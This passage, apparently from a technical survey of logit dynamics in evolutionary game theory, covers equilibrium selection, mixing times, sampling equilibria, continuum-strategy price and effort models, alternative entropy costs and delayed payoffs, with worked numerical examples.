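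μ(x + 1/N)/μ(x) ≈ (1 − x)L_1(x) / (x L_2(x)) = exp((3x − 1)/η) · (1 − x)/x.

The logarithm of the right side is G′(x)/η, where the perturbed potential G(x) is x² + (1 − x)²/2 plus η times the entropy. Summing these logarithms over the steps shows that μ(x) is roughly proportional to exp(N·G(x)/η). The population therefore spends most of its time near the highest peak of G, and the odds of finding it there rather than elsewhere grow exponentially with N.

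At η = 0.2, G is 1.000 at the upper rest point, 0.501 at the lower one and 0.456 at the unstable one between them. Even with 20 players, the population is more than 10^20 times as likely to be at the upper rest point as at the lower one in the long run.

To leave the worse standard, the population must cross the low point of G at 26.5 percent. This takes an expected time of about 25·exp(0.227·N), where the exponent is N/η times the drop in G from the lower rest point to that low point. For the return, the exponent is 2.72·N. In a direct calculation, 20 players who all start on standard 2 take about 2,500 units of time before half of them use standard 1. With 100 players it takes about 180 billion, and with 1,000 players about 10^100. For a population this large, the differential equation is more useful, and it predicts that the population stays with the standard it started on.

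The drop in G is much smaller closer to the noise threshold of 0.321, where the lower rest point vanishes. At η = 0.3, the exponent is 0.0116·N, and 1,000 players need about 2.5 million units of time.

### Risk dominance and the cost of mistakes

As the noise vanishes, the entropy term disappears from G, and in the long run the population spends most of its time at whichever convention has the higher potential. In a two-strategy coordination game, this is the *risk-dominant* convention, whose strategy is the best response when half the population uses each strategy. Lawrence Blume proved this in 1993. Standard 1 is risk-dominant here because its payoff at an even split is 1, while the other standard's is 0.5.

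The risk-dominant convention can have the lower payoff. With payoff rows (4, 0) and (3, 2), everyone gets 4 if all use strategy 1 and 2 if all use strategy 2. But when the population is evenly split, strategy 1 gives 2 and strategy 2 gives 2.5, so strategy 2 is risk-dominant. When noise is low, a population that revises by the logit rule spends almost all its time at the convention where everyone uses strategy 2. Theodore Turocy showed in 2005 that the curve of logit equilibria that starts at uniform choice also ends at the risk-dominant convention.

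*Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games* (Staudigl, 2012) studies selection through the path out of each convention whose probability vanishes most slowly as the noise η falls. Under the logit rule, a mistake that gives up payoff π has a probability of approximately exp(−π/η), so this is the path with the smallest total payoff loss. In the game with two standards, the first player to leave standard 2 gives up 1. The loss falls steadily to zero as the share using standard 1 approaches 1/3, so N/3 players give up an average of 1/2 each, for a total of N/6. The first player to leave standard 1 gives up 2, and 2N/3 players must switch at an average loss of 1, for a total of 2N/3. At very low noise, the times to leave standards 2 and 1 are therefore roughly exp(N/(6η)) and exp(2N/(3η)), respectively.

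At η = 0.2, the first of these formulas gives an exponent of 0.833·N instead of the correct 0.227·N. The formula leaves out entropy, which shortens the wait because many different groups of players can make the necessary mistakes.

The unlikelihood of a mistake depends on the choice rule. If mistakes are random mutations, all are equally unlikely. Under probit choice, where the payoff shocks are normally distributed, the unlikelihood is π²/2. All three rules select standard 1 in this game, but they can disagree in others. Suppose standard 1's payoff is lower by about 1 when fewer than 40 percent use it, and higher by about 0.1 otherwise. Random mutations select standard 1, since fewer players have to err to reach it than to leave it. Logit choice selects standard 2, because the mistakes needed to leave it have a total unlikelihood of about 0.4·N, compared with only about 0.06·N for leaving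 standard 1. Staudigl concludes from earlier work that stochastic models of this type cannot provide a theory of selection that is robust to such details.

### How long the process takes to forget its start

Computer scientists measure convergence by the mixing time, the number of revisions needed for the distribution of states to get close to the stationary one from any starting state. "Close" usually means that the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two distributions. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves the first general bounds on the mixing time for large classes of games.

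In potential games at low noise, the mixing time is approximately exp(ζ/η), where ζ is a potential barrier. Suppose players switch strategies one at a time, moving from one list of everyone's strategies to another with at least as high a potential. ζ is the furthest the potential must fall below its starting value, over all such pairs of lists. In the game with two standards and payoffs averaged over opponents, ζ is about N/6, which is also the fall in potential needed to leave the worse standard. The upper and lower bounds on the mixing time agree only in the exponent, and only as η goes to zero with the number of players fixed.

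At high noise, the mixing time is at most of order N log N revisions, about as many as it takes for all N players to revise at least once. But when payoffs are averages over opponents, the theorem behind this bound applies only if the noise grows in proportion to N, so it covers only a small part of the range of noise levels at which convergence is fast.

If every player has a dominant strategy, the mixing time has an upper bound that does not depend on the noise. A player revising among m strategies chooses the dominant one with probability at least 1/m, so everyone will eventually choose it within the same short period. The bound is of order m^N·N log N, and in some games the mixing time is exponential in N. For example, suppose everyone earns 0 if all players choose strategy 0, and −1 otherwise. Strategy 0 is weakly dominant because it never earns a player less than another strategy, but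 it earns more only when everyone else has chosen it.

The mixing time also depends on who meets whom. Suppose two standards are equally good and each player's payoff is the average over their partners. If everyone meets everyone, the barrier is N/4 and the mixing time grows like exp(N/(4η)). If players stand in a ring and each meets only the two neighbours, Auletta and colleagues prove that the mixing time is at most of order exp(1/η)·N log N. Once a small group of neighbours on the ring has adopted the other standard, a player at the border has one neighbour on each standard and is indifferent between them. The group can therefore expand without any player switching to a lower payoff, so the barrier does not grow with the population.

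Useful predictions are possible even when the mixing time is long. Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, study metastable distributions, which are not stationary but barely change for a very long time. They prove that in a broad class of potential games, every starting state leads to such a distribution, and that the population reaches it in polynomial time unless the noise is very low. The distribution persists for longer than any polynomial in the number of players. If two equally good standards compete and everyone meets everyone, the mixing time is polynomial above η = 1/2, where the logit dynamic has one rest point, and longer than any polynomial below it, where the dynamic has three. Below this threshold, a population with a clear majority on one standard soon settles into random fluctuations around that standard, which can last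 longer than any realistic period of observation.

Their result does not extend to all potential games. Ferraioli and Ventre construct one in which the time to leave a certain state grows faster than any polynomial in the number of players but more slowly than every function in a faster-growing family, so neither description applies.

### Stochastic fictitious play

In stochastic fictitious play, a few players apply the logit rule to the average of one another's past choices. The expected change in this average points in the same direction as the logit dynamic. But after t rounds, one more round changes the average by only about 1/t, while a revision in a population of N always changes the state by 1/N. Convergence results for fictitious play therefore hold as time goes to infinity, and those for populations hold as N goes to infinity.

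Because its steps shrink, fictitious play follows the differential equation more and more slowly, with each doubling of the number of rounds covering about log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time. At η = 0.4, the logit dynamic takes 5.6 units to go from everyone using the worse standard to a majority using the better one. If two players both used the worse standard for the first 100 rounds, they would have to play until about round 27,000 before half of all their past choices were for the better one.

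The shrinking steps also allow the process to settle. When two conventions are stable, chance events early on can determine which one the players reach, and later shocks become too small to move them away from it. A population, by contrast, can always switch between conventions, so its long-run distribution does not depend on early events.

Hofbauer and Sandholm illustrate another difference with the earlier example of a flow round a circle with a single rest point. Under fictitious play, the average slows down near the rest point, but random shocks eventually carry it past, so it keeps returning to every part of the circle. A finite population also keeps circling, but it moves so slowly near the rest point that it spends almost all its time there. Its stationary distribution is therefore concentrated at the rest point, which gives a more precise prediction than fictitious play does.

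The two models apply the same operations in opposite orders. Fictitious play averages past choices, then approximates the motion of that average by a differential equation. The population model approximates the motion of current behaviour, then averages it over time.

### Seeing only k opponents

Suppose again that the population is infinite, but that revisers do not know the state x. Osawa assumes that each reviser observes the strategies of k randomly chosen members of the population, treats the shares w in this sample as the true state, and applies the logit rule. The probability of choosing strategy i, written L_i^k(x), is the average of L_i(w) over all possible samples. A *sampling logit equilibrium* is a state with x = L^k(x), and the corresponding dynamic is dx/dt = L^k(x) − x.

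Sampling can change choices considerably. Suppose that 10 percent of the population uses standard 1 and η = 0.2. A reviser who knows this share chooses standard 1 with probability 0.03. A reviser who sees only two people has a 19 percent chance of meeting at least one user of standard 1, and then almost always chooses it. This reviser's overall probability of choosing standard 1 is 0.18, so standard 1 gains users, whereas it would lose them if revisers knew the true share.

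When k is large, Osawa shows that sampling approximately multiplies each logit probability by a correction:

L_i^k(x) ≈ L_i(x) · (1 + (v_i − v̄) + (q_i − q̄)),

where v̄ and q̄ are averages of v_i and q_i weighted by the logit probabilities. The two terms are

v_i = r_i · C r_i / (2kη²) and q_i = Σ_j Σ_l C_jl ∂²F_i/∂x_j∂x_l / (2kη).

The matrix C is the covariance matrix of a single observation, with C_jj = x_j(1 − x_j) and C_jl = −x_j x_l for j ≠ l. The vector r_i is the gradient of F_i minus the logit-weighted average of the gradients of all the F_k.

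Multiplying v_i and q_i by η puts them in units of payoff. The *variance premium* ηv_i is the variance of the sampling error in strategy i's relative payoff, divided by 2η. The *curvature premium* ηq_i is the average amount by which sampling overstates strategy i's payoff. For large k, a sampling logit equilibrium is therefore close to an ordinary logit equilibrium of a game with payoffs F_i + ηv_i + ηq_i.

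The variance premium arises because a strategy's weight in the logit rule, exp(F_i/η), is a convex function of its payoff. A sample that overestimates the payoff therefore raises the weight more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. At η = 0.1, overestimating the payoff by 0.1 multiplies the weight by 2.72, and underestimating it by 0.1 multiplies the weight by 0.37. If both errors are equally likely, the average weight rises by 54 percent, even though the estimated payoff is correct on average.

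The curvature premium arises earlier, when the player calculates payoffs from the sample. It is zero under random matching, since payoffs are then linear in the shares. For a nonlinear example, Osawa uses a congestion game with payoffs (−x_1, −2x_2²), whose Nash equilibrium is the even split, where both payoffs are −0.5. In samples of ten, the average estimate is still −0.5 for strategy 1 but −0.55 for strategy 2, because a crowded sample lowers the estimated payoff of strategy 2 by more than an uncrowded one raises it. More than half of the population then uses strategy 1 in equilibrium. A different way of estimating payoffs from the sample could change or remove this premium.

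### A bias toward the worse strategy

In two-strategy games with random matching, only the variance premium remains. Let λ be the rate at which strategy 1's payoff advantage rises with its share, so λ = 3 for the two standards. The correction for strategy 1 is

v_1 − v̄ = L_2(1 − 2L_1) · λ²x_1x_2 / (2kη²).

The bias is positive when L_1 is below one half, meaning that strategy 1 has the lower payoff, so sampling favors the worse strategy. This happens because the probability of choosing a strategy is an S-shaped function of its payoff advantage, convex where the probability is below one half and concave where it is above. Symmetric sampling errors therefore raise low probabilities and lower high ones. With k = 100, η = 0.2 and 20 percent of the population on standard 1, sampling raises the probability of choosing it from 11.9 to about 13.4 percent. The bias vanishes when everyone uses the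 same strategy, because every sample then matches the population.

Near a mixed Nash equilibrium x*, the leading effect of sampling is to move the rest point by a further

−λ x*(1 − x*)(1 − 2x*) / (2kη).

This shift is in the same direction as the one logit noise already causes. For the two standards, it equals −1/(9kη). At η = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the unstable rest point moves from 30.6 to about 30.5 percent, so standard 1 needs slightly fewer early users to spread.

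The approximation is accurate when kη² is large. Sampling errors in the shares are of order 1/√k, and they must be small relative to η, which is roughly the smallest payoff difference that affects logit choice noticeably. At η = 0.1, this requires samples of several hundred or more. Osawa suggests that low noise and large samples may go together, because people in familiar situations choose more precisely and have seen more of what others do. But the condition also means that the two premiums describe only small corrections to logit choice.

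If k grows and η falls so that √k·η approaches a constant τ, neither source of error becomes negligible. For random matching in one population, Osawa proves that the sampling equilibrium near an interior Nash equilibrium is then at a distance of order 1/√k from it, provided every small change in the state alters some payoff difference. At this sampling equilibrium, players behave as if payoffs had two shocks, a normally distributed one from sampling and a Gumbel one from logit choice. As τ goes to zero, only the sampling error remains. For the two standards, the rest point is then approximately 1/3 − 0.203/√k, or 31.3 percent with k = 100. At this state, about one sample in three contains enough users of standard 1 to make it the better choice. Even with both kinds of error, the rest point is unstable in coordination games and stable in strictly contractive ones.

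### Very small samples

When each reviser observes only one opponent, every population game has exactly one sampling logit equilibrium at each noise level, and it is globally asymptotically stable. A reviser who sees an opponent using strategy j chooses strategy i with a fixed probability, so the vector of choice probabilities, L¹(x), is linear in the population state x.

For the two standards at η = 0.2, 99.3 percent of the population uses standard 1 at this equilibrium, but convergence is slow. A reviser almost always copies the person observed, and standard 1 spreads only because the rare mistakes in its favour are more likely than those in favour of standard 2. If everyone starts on standard 2, standard 1 takes about 104 units of time to reach a majority.

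With two observations the equilibrium is again unique and globally stable in all two-strategy games, and here convergence is much faster. When few people use standard 1, a sample of two is almost twice as likely as a sample of one to contain one of them, and a single sighting is usually enough for the reviser to adopt it. Standard 1 therefore reaches a majority after only 5.7 units of time. (Some noise is still necessary, since a population in which no one used standard 1 would otherwise never observe it.)

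For larger samples, the result depends on how many users of standard 1 a reviser needs to see. A strategy is *1/k-dominant* if it is a best response whenever at least a share 1/k of the population uses it. Osawa proves that a two-strategy coordination game with random matching has a single, globally stable sampling equilibrium at every noise level exactly when its risk-dominant strategy is 1/k-dominant. As the noise vanishes, this equilibrium converges to the risk-dominant convention. In the example, standard 1 is at least as good as standard 2 once a third of the sample uses it, so the condition holds for k up to 3.

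With four observations (k = 4), a single user of standard 1 makes up only a quarter of the sample, so standard 2 looks better. At low enough noise there are again three rest points. At η = 0.15, the unstable one is at about 11 percent, compared with 29 percent when players know the true state, so the better standard still needs far fewer early users.

Small samples can also remove the extreme waiting times of finite populations. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed this in 2013 for a model with the same average motion as Osawa's. When standard 1's advantage is large enough relative to the sample size, the expected time until half the players use it stays below a fixed limit, however many players there are. With full information and η = 0.2, by contrast, 1,000 players need about 10^100 units of time.

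The uniqueness result for two observations can fail in games with three or more strategies, but sampling can still select one equilibrium in such games. Osawa analyses a game with payoff rows (6, 0, 0), (5, 7, 5) and (0, 5, 8), in which each of the three pure states is a strict Nash equilibrium. At η = 0.3, the ordinary logit dynamic has several stable rest points. If revising players see only two opponents, every path converges to a state where nearly everyone plays strategy 3.

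## Choosing from a continuum: prices and effort levels

A shop can charge any price in a range, and a worker can choose any level of effort. Such strategies form a continuum, so a list of shares can no longer describe the population.

Kenneth Burdett and Kenneth Judd's 1983 model explains why sellers charge different prices for identical goods. Production costs nothing, the good is worth 1 to every consumer, and each seller sets a price x between 0 and 1. Some consumers see one randomly chosen price and pay it. The others see two prices and buy at the lower one, or pick a seller at random if the prices are equal.

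Suppose that two thirds of consumers see only one price and that there is one consumer per seller. A seller who is cheaper than everyone else then sells 4/3 units on average, and the most expensive seller sells 2/3. If H(x) is the share of sellers charging at most x, and no prices tie, the payoff to price x is

F(x) = (2/3) · x · (2 − H(x)).

In the only Nash equilibrium, H(x) = 2 − 1/x for prices between 1/2 and 1. Every price in this range earns 2/3, and lower prices earn less.

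Sellers cannot all charge the same positive price x in equilibrium, because a tiny price cut would raise a seller's sales from 1 to 4/3. If prices must lie on a grid, however, even the smallest possible cut may reduce a seller's earnings. For example, if prices are multiples of 1/4 and everyone charges 3/4, each seller earns 3/4, while switching to 1/2 or to 1 would earn only 2/3. Everyone charging 3/4 is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, which the original model lacks. Everyone charging 1 is another Nash equilibrium, because a seller who cuts to 3/4 still earns 1.

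A fine enough grid removes these two equilibria, but ties still matter. The condition that two neighbouring prices both earn a given payoff determines only the combined share of sellers at those prices. *The Continuous Logit Dynamic and Price Dispersion* (Lahkar and Riedel, 2014) notes that the grid version has several mixed equilibria, and therefore defines the logit dynamic directly on the interval.

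### Measures and densities

The population state is now a probability measure P, which assigns to each set A of prices the share P(A) of sellers whose price is in A. The logit response L(P) has the density

l(x) = exp(F(x)/η) / ∫ exp(F(y)/η) dy,

and the logit dynamic is an equation for every set of prices at once:

dP(A)/dt = L(P)(A) − P(A).

If everyone starts at a price of 3/4, the share still charging exactly 3/4 falls as exp(−t), to 5 percent after three units of time. The other sellers' prices have a density, since each was drawn from a logit response.

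The best response dynamic is not defined at this starting state. Any price slightly below 3/4 beats 3/4, but a price still closer to 3/4 is always better. The logit response is defined there, and at η = 0.05, 93 percent of revisers choose a price between 0.65 and 0.75.

The entropy of a choice density y(x) is −∫ y(x) log y(x) dx. Unlike entropy over a finite list of choices, it can be negative. A uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as the interval shrinks. *Graphon Mean-Field Logit Dynamic* (2025) treats low entropy as a cost of sophistication, which is higher for more concentrated choices. Choosing a single price with positive probability would have an infinite cost, so the logit response always has a density. A logit equilibrium is its own logit response, so it has a density too.

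The density also depends on the scale used to measure strategies. Measuring prices in logarithms puts more weight on low prices, just as listing a strategy twice in a finite game gives it more weight.

Suppose that workers choose an effort x between 0 and 1 and have payoffs

F(x) = x(0.2 + 0.6a) − x²/2,

where a is average effort. The best effort is 0.2 + 0.6a, and in the Nash equilibrium everyone chooses 1/2. At the logit equilibrium, effort follows a normal distribution centred on 1/2 and cut off at 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of about √η. At η = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1. Halving it requires a quarter of the noise. This spread is much larger than near a strict Nash equilibrium of a finite game, because efforts close to 1/2 are almost as good as 1/2 itself.

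### A bound without log n

In a game with n strategies, the best payoff at a logit equilibrium exceeds the average payoff by at most η log n. This bound grows without limit as n increases, even when the actual gap stays small. Suppose effort x in [0, 1] earns exactly x at every state, and let η = 0.1. On the continuum, the logit density is proportional to exp(10x), and the average payoff is 0.90, which is 0.10 below the best. The bound is 0.23 for a grid of ten efforts and 1.38 for a grid of a million, which is more than the whole range of payoffs.

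The sharper bound, η times the entropy, is false on the continuum. The entropy of this density is −1.30, so the bound is negative while the loss is positive. The proof for finitely many strategies requires that the logarithm of the best strategy's share is never positive, but here the density at the best effort is 10, and its logarithm is 2.30.

A different comparison gives a valid bound. The logit response maximises the average payoff plus η times the entropy. It therefore does at least as well as a uniform choice over a band of width w that includes the best strategy. If payoffs change by at most K per unit of x, the band's average payoff is at most Kw/2 below the best, and its entropy is log w. No density on the interval from 0 to 1 has positive entropy, so the loss at a logit equilibrium is at most Kw/2 − η log w. Choosing w = 2η/K, which must not exceed 1, gives

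max F − average F ≤ η (1 + log(K/(2η))).

In the example this is 0.26. A multiple of K/η now replaces the number of strategies n, where K/η is roughly the number of pieces the interval must be cut into for payoffs to vary by only η within each. The bound still goes to zero with η, but more slowly than η does.

The price model also satisfies this bound, with K = 4/3. A lower price never reduces sales, and sales are at most 4/3, so pricing just below the best price lowers profit by at most 4/3 per unit of price reduction. At η = 0.01, average profit is within 0.052 of the best profit.

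### Two ways to measure distance

Lahkar and Riedel needed two distances between populations. The *strong* distance is twice the largest difference between the shares that two populations assign to any set of strategies. The *weak* distance is small when the populations' distribution functions are close. If everyone charges 0.50 in one population and 0.51 in another, the strong distance is 2, its maximum, while the weak distance is 0.01. In a finite game, convergence under one distance implies convergence under the other.

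The proof that paths exist uses the strong distance. If payoffs are bounded and satisfy a Lipschitz condition in this distance, exactly one path leaves each starting state, and it varies continuously with that state. The proof extends the equation from probability measures to a complete linear space of signed measures, applies the Picard–Lindelöf theorem there, and shows that a path starting at a probability measure stays within the set of probability measures. The price model meets these conditions even though it allows ties.

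With finitely many strategies, the proof that a logit equilibrium exists applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to the simplex, which is compact, meaning that every sequence of states has a subsequence that converges. The set of probability measures on an interval is not compact in the strong distance. For example, if everyone charges 1/2 in one population, 1/3 in the next, 1/4 in the next and so on, any two of these populations are at distance 2, so no subsequence converges. The set is compact in the weak distance, and Schauder's theorem, an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's, then gives an equilibrium if the logit response is continuous. Payoffs in the price model are discontinuous at ties, but ties can occur at only countably many prices, which have total length zero and so do not affect the integrals in the logit formula.

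For small η, logit equilibria are close to Nash equilibria only in the weak sense. In the effort game above, the logit equilibrium is always at strong distance 2 from the Nash equilibrium, because the logit equilibrium has a density and the Nash equilibrium puts everyone at a single point. Lahkar and Riedel prove that, for continuous payoffs, every weak limit of logit equilibria as η goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. The proof compares small intervals instead of single strategies. If every strategy in one interval has a payoff at least ε higher than every strategy in another, the ratio of the first interval's population share to the second's is at least exp(ε/η) times the ratio of their lengths, so the second interval's share goes to zero as η does.

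This theorem does not directly cover the price model, whose payoffs are discontinuous, but the payoff bound extends the result to it. If many sellers bunched ever more closely around one price as η fell, a price just below theirs would earn more than their average by a fixed amount. The bound rules this out. The limit therefore has no ties and must be the unique Nash equilibrium.

### Convergence by class of game

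The finite-strategy Lyapunov functions for potential and contractive games carry over to a continuum of strategies, with integrals in place of sums. But they contain entropy, which is not continuous in the weak distance. For example, a population concentrated on thousands of very narrow, evenly spaced intervals is weakly close to the uniform distribution, yet its entropy can be arbitrarily low. The functions behave better in the strong distance, but the set of population states is not compact in that distance.

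In their working paper, Lahkar and Riedel could therefore prove only a mixed form of stability for contractive games: a path that starts strongly close to the logit equilibrium stays weakly close to it. Steven Perkins and David Leslie, working independently on fictitious play, supplied the missing step. If payoffs vary smoothly, all logit responses have densities between fixed positive bounds, with bounded slopes. The set of such densities is compact even in the strong distance. By time t, all but a share exp(−t) of the population has drawn its strategy from such a density, so every path approaches this compact set. Perkins and Leslie used this to prove convergence from every starting state in two-player zero-sum games.

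The version published in 2015, *The logit dynamic for games with continuous strategy sets*, builds on their result. It proves strong convergence to a logit equilibrium in both potential and contractive games, from any starting state with a bounded density. The equilibrium is unique in contractive games.

Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2022) later addressed supermodular games in *A Deterministic Approximation Approach to the Continuum Logit Dynamic*. They replace the interval of strategies with a grid and the continuum of players with N individuals. They then apply Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem for finitely many strategies and let first N and then the number of strategies grow. For supermodular games with random matching and a mild irreducibility condition, they conclude that the population comes close to the set of logit equilibria and stays close for a long finite time.

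Their main example has payoffs m(x)a − c(x), where a is average effort and m is increasing, and here a shorter argument works. Revisers respond only to a, so

da/dt = A(a) − a,

where A(a) is the mean of the logit density at average effort a. A single variable that follows such an equation cannot cycle, so average effort converges, and the whole distribution follows it. In the effort game above, the slope of A is at most 0.6, so there is only one equilibrium.

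### Do prices settle?

The price model belongs to none of these convergent classes. To test whether it is contractive, let some sellers change their prices and let Z(x) be the resulting change in H(x). The payoff to price x changes by −(2/3)xZ(x). Weighting these changes by the movements of sellers and integrating by parts gives

−(2/3) ∫ x Z(x) dZ(x) = (1/3) ∫ Z(x)² dx,

which is positive. Sellers who switch therefore gain more on the prices they join than on those they leave, the reverse of the condition for a contractive game.

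High noise still produces convergence. If the payoff at each price differs by at most δ between two states, the strong distance between the states' logit responses is at most δ/η, where η is the noise level. In this market, δ is at most a third of the distance between the states, apart from ties, which have no effect. Any two paths therefore approach each other when η exceeds 1/3.

At low noise, sellers keep undercutting one another. Once nearly everyone charges about 1/2, a seller earns more by charging 1 and selling only to consumers who see no other price, so prices jump back up. In earlier work on the grid version, Lahkar proved that the logit equilibria near the mixed Nash equilibria are unstable when η is low enough. In his simulations, prices approached a cycle, even with 100 steps in the grid. Lahkar and Riedel cite field and laboratory studies consistent with price dispersion as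 a cycle.

Instability remains a conjecture for the continuous model. The usual proof involves calculating eigenvalues, and Lahkar and Riedel knew of no suitable theory for dynamics on measures. They prove instead that paths on an ever finer grid converge to the path of the continuous model over any fixed period. The cycles could still shrink to nothing as the grid is refined, but Lahkar and Riedel consider this unlikely because the simulated cycle hardly changes once the grid is fine enough.

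### Other costs

The entropy cost is one choice among many. Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2021), in *Generalized Perturbed Best Response Dynamics with a Continuum of Strategies*, study revisers who maximise their average payoff minus η times a general convex cost. Their main examples are the usual (Shannon) entropy, the Tsallis entropy (with a parameter γ between 0 and 1) and the Burg entropy, −∫ log y(x) dx. Mukherjee (2025), in *On Perturbed Best Response Learning and Equilibrium Selection*, interprets all three as control costs and sees no reason in advance to prefer Shannon's.

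At a rest point with density p, all strategies again have the same virtual payoff, but the term added to the true payoff depends on the cost. The constant θ in the table makes the density integrate to 1.

| Cost | Term added to the payoff | Density at a rest point |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | −η log p | proportional to exp(F/η) |
| Tsallis, γ = 1/2 | 2η/√p | 4η²/(θ − F)² |
| Burg | η/p | η/(θ − F) |

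Compared with a strategy of density 1, a strategy of density 0.01 receives an extra 4.6η under Shannon, 18η under Tsallis and 99η under Burg. Bad strategies therefore remain much more common under the Burg cost. A strategy of density 100 loses 4.6η, 1.8η and 0.99η respectively, so the Burg cost also discourages crowding at the best strategies least.

Lahkar and colleagues extend the main results on paths, equilibria and convergence in potential and contractive games to this wider family, under technical conditions. For instance, the limit is a Nash equilibrium if moving a small share of the population changes the cost only slightly. They do not give the costs a counterpart in random shocks, and they leave open whether one exists. Independent Gumbel shocks for every strategy would not work, because the expected largest of n such shocks grows like η log n.

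The cost can determine which Nash equilibrium the population approaches. In Mukherjee's example, firms choose outputs between 0 and 1, and a firm producing x earns x(0.8 − a), where a is average output. Every distribution with an average of 0.8 is a Nash equilibrium. In simulations that started from a uniform distribution, with η as low as 0.006, the three costs led to visibly different distributions. Mukherjee thought an analytical answer was infeasible and conjectured that the limits differ.

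They follow directly from the densities in the table, however. Payoffs are linear in x, so each cost allows a one-parameter family of densities, and the average of 0.8 picks out one member as η goes to zero:

| Cost | Limiting density | Value at x = 0 | Value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | proportional to exp(4.80x) | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| Tsallis, γ = 1/2 | proportional to 1/(1.148 − x)² | 0.13 | 7.8 |
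| Burg | proportional to 1/(1.008 − x) | 0.21 | 25 |

Each limit is the Nash equilibrium with the lowest cost, which for the Shannon cost means the highest entropy. In another game, whose Nash equilibria are isolated, Mukherjee found that all three costs led to the same equilibrium from the same starting point.

### A cap on the cost

In all these models the noise level η is fixed, and the entropy cost varies with the state. *Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints* (Yoshioka and Tanaka, 2026) instead limits the entropy cost of concentrating choices to at most ε, and adjusts η at each state so that the cost equals ε. Doubling every payoff then doubles η and leaves choices unchanged.

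A strict cap fails when all strategies pay the same. The logit response is then uniform at every η, its cost is zero, and no noise level uses up the budget. Yoshioka and Tanaka therefore add a small term and require

∫ l(x) log l(x) dx + ω/η = ε.

The left side rises as η falls, so exactly one noise level solves the equation, and that level is never below ω/ε. With this lower bound and Lipschitz payoffs that are never nearly flat, each starting state provably has exactly one path. The model also allows players of different types.

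In the test case, anglers choose how often to fish and are more enthusiastic when others fish more. Each type of angler has a single Nash effort, between 0.40 and 0.55. With ε = 1 and ω = 0, the average effort of every type is within 0.0000015 of its Nash effort. Individual efforts vary far more, since an entropy cost of 1 implies a standard deviation of about 0.09. With ω = 0.01, the averages are still within 0.0013 of the Nash efforts, but the distribution changes considerably, with the entropy cost using only 52 percent of the budget and the standard deviation rising to about 0.14.

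Yoshioka and Tanaka also apply the model to a stretch of the Hii River in Japan, where a planned hydroelectric scheme may divert water from a dam. In their simulations, diverting more water makes the river more suitable for ayu, a popular fish, and anglers visit more often. They present this as a demonstration rather than a forecast because they had no data on how anglers respond to the quality of the fishing grounds.

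## Delayed payoffs, and rules that settle exactly at Nash equilibrium

So far, revising players have responded to current payoffs. In practice, traffic reports arrive late, and people judge a strategy partly by how it did last week. Delay can make a population oscillate even in a game where the logit dynamic would otherwise always converge.

Take two identical roads that slow down as they fill, with payoffs −x_1 and −x_2. This game is contractive, so without delay every path converges to the even split. Now suppose drivers see the traffic as it was d units of time ago. If m is the excess share on road 1, small departures from the even split follow

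dm/dt = −m(t − d)/(2η) − m(t).

The first term represents the drivers' reaction to outdated information. They keep moving to the road that used to be emptier after it has filled up, and then rush back. The table shows the longest delay at which the even split is still stable, measured in units of the average time between a driver's revisions.

| Noise level η | Longest harmless delay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
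| 0.2 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 or more | no limit |

When η ≥ 1/2, the response to delayed payoffs is never stronger than the direct pull −m towards the even split, so no delay can cause lasting oscillations.

### Payoffs with memory

Park, Martins and Shamma (2019), in *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model*, treat the payoffs as a system with its own differential equation. The population state x feeds into this system, and the reported payoffs p come out and guide the revisers. In the *smoothing* model, each report drifts toward the true payoff at a rate λ:

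dp_i/dt = λ(F_i(x) − p_i).

Park and Leonard (2023), in *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, derive this equation from shared experience. Each reviser reports the payoff of their current strategy, and everyone updates a common estimate for that strategy. Each report on a rare strategy gets more weight because there are fewer of them.

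Smoothing alone can make zero-sum rock–paper–scissors cycle. The centre is unstable under the logit dynamic with smoothed payoffs when η is below √λ/(√3(1 + λ)). This threshold peaks at 0.289, when λ = 1. It approaches zero when smoothing is very fast, because the smoothed payoffs are then accurate, and when smoothing is very slow, because they hardly react to the population.

### Surplus and deficit

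To find out when such systems settle, Park and colleagues study the population and the payoffs separately. If V is the velocity of the population state, the sum Σ V_i dp_i/dt is positive when reported payoffs rise, on balance, for the strategies that are gaining users, so that payoffs reinforce the change that caused them. The payoff system has a *deficit* ν if this sum, accumulated over time, never exceeds ν times the accumulated squared speed |V|² = Σ V_i² by more than a fixed amount.

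Without delay, the deficit is zero in a contractive game and at most M in any game, where the sensitivity M is the most that payoffs can change per unit of distance between states. A fixed delay d of any length also gives a deficit of at most M, because the reinforcement is at most M times the product of the current speed and the speed d time units ago, and this product is at most the average of the two squared speeds. If the delay varies and can shrink at a rate of up to B, Park and Leonard's bound on the deficit is M(1 + B/2).

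The revision rule needs a matching property, δ-passivity, which limits how much movement a given change in payoffs can sustain. The δ indicates that the property concerns rates of change. To derive it for logit, take the Lyapunov function from contractive games and put the reported payoffs p in place of F(x). The resulting function S is what the population could still gain, in payoff plus η times entropy, if the reports stayed fixed. Its rate of change is

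dS/dt = Σ V_i dp_i/dt − η Σ (L_i − x_i)(log L_i − log x_i),

where L is the logit response to p. The logarithm has a slope of at least 1 between 0 and 1, so the last sum is at least |V|². Therefore

dS/dt ≤ Σ V_i dp_i/dt − η|V|².

The second term is the rule's *surplus*, here equal to η. It comes from the entropy term, which makes people spread their choices across strategies instead of all choosing the one with the best report.

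Integrating this inequality shows that S is at most a constant minus (η − ν) times the accumulated squared speed. Since S is never negative, the accumulated squared speed must be finite if η exceeds ν, so the movement dies out. Park and colleagues prove that S then goes to zero and the population approaches the set of logit equilibria. Without delay, η > M also ensures that the logit equilibrium is unique and globally asymptotically stable.

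### Why the bound is twice the threshold

With two equally good technical standards, the payoffs are F = (x_1, x_2) and M = 1. The passivity condition requires η > 1, but the even split is globally stable whenever η > 1/2.

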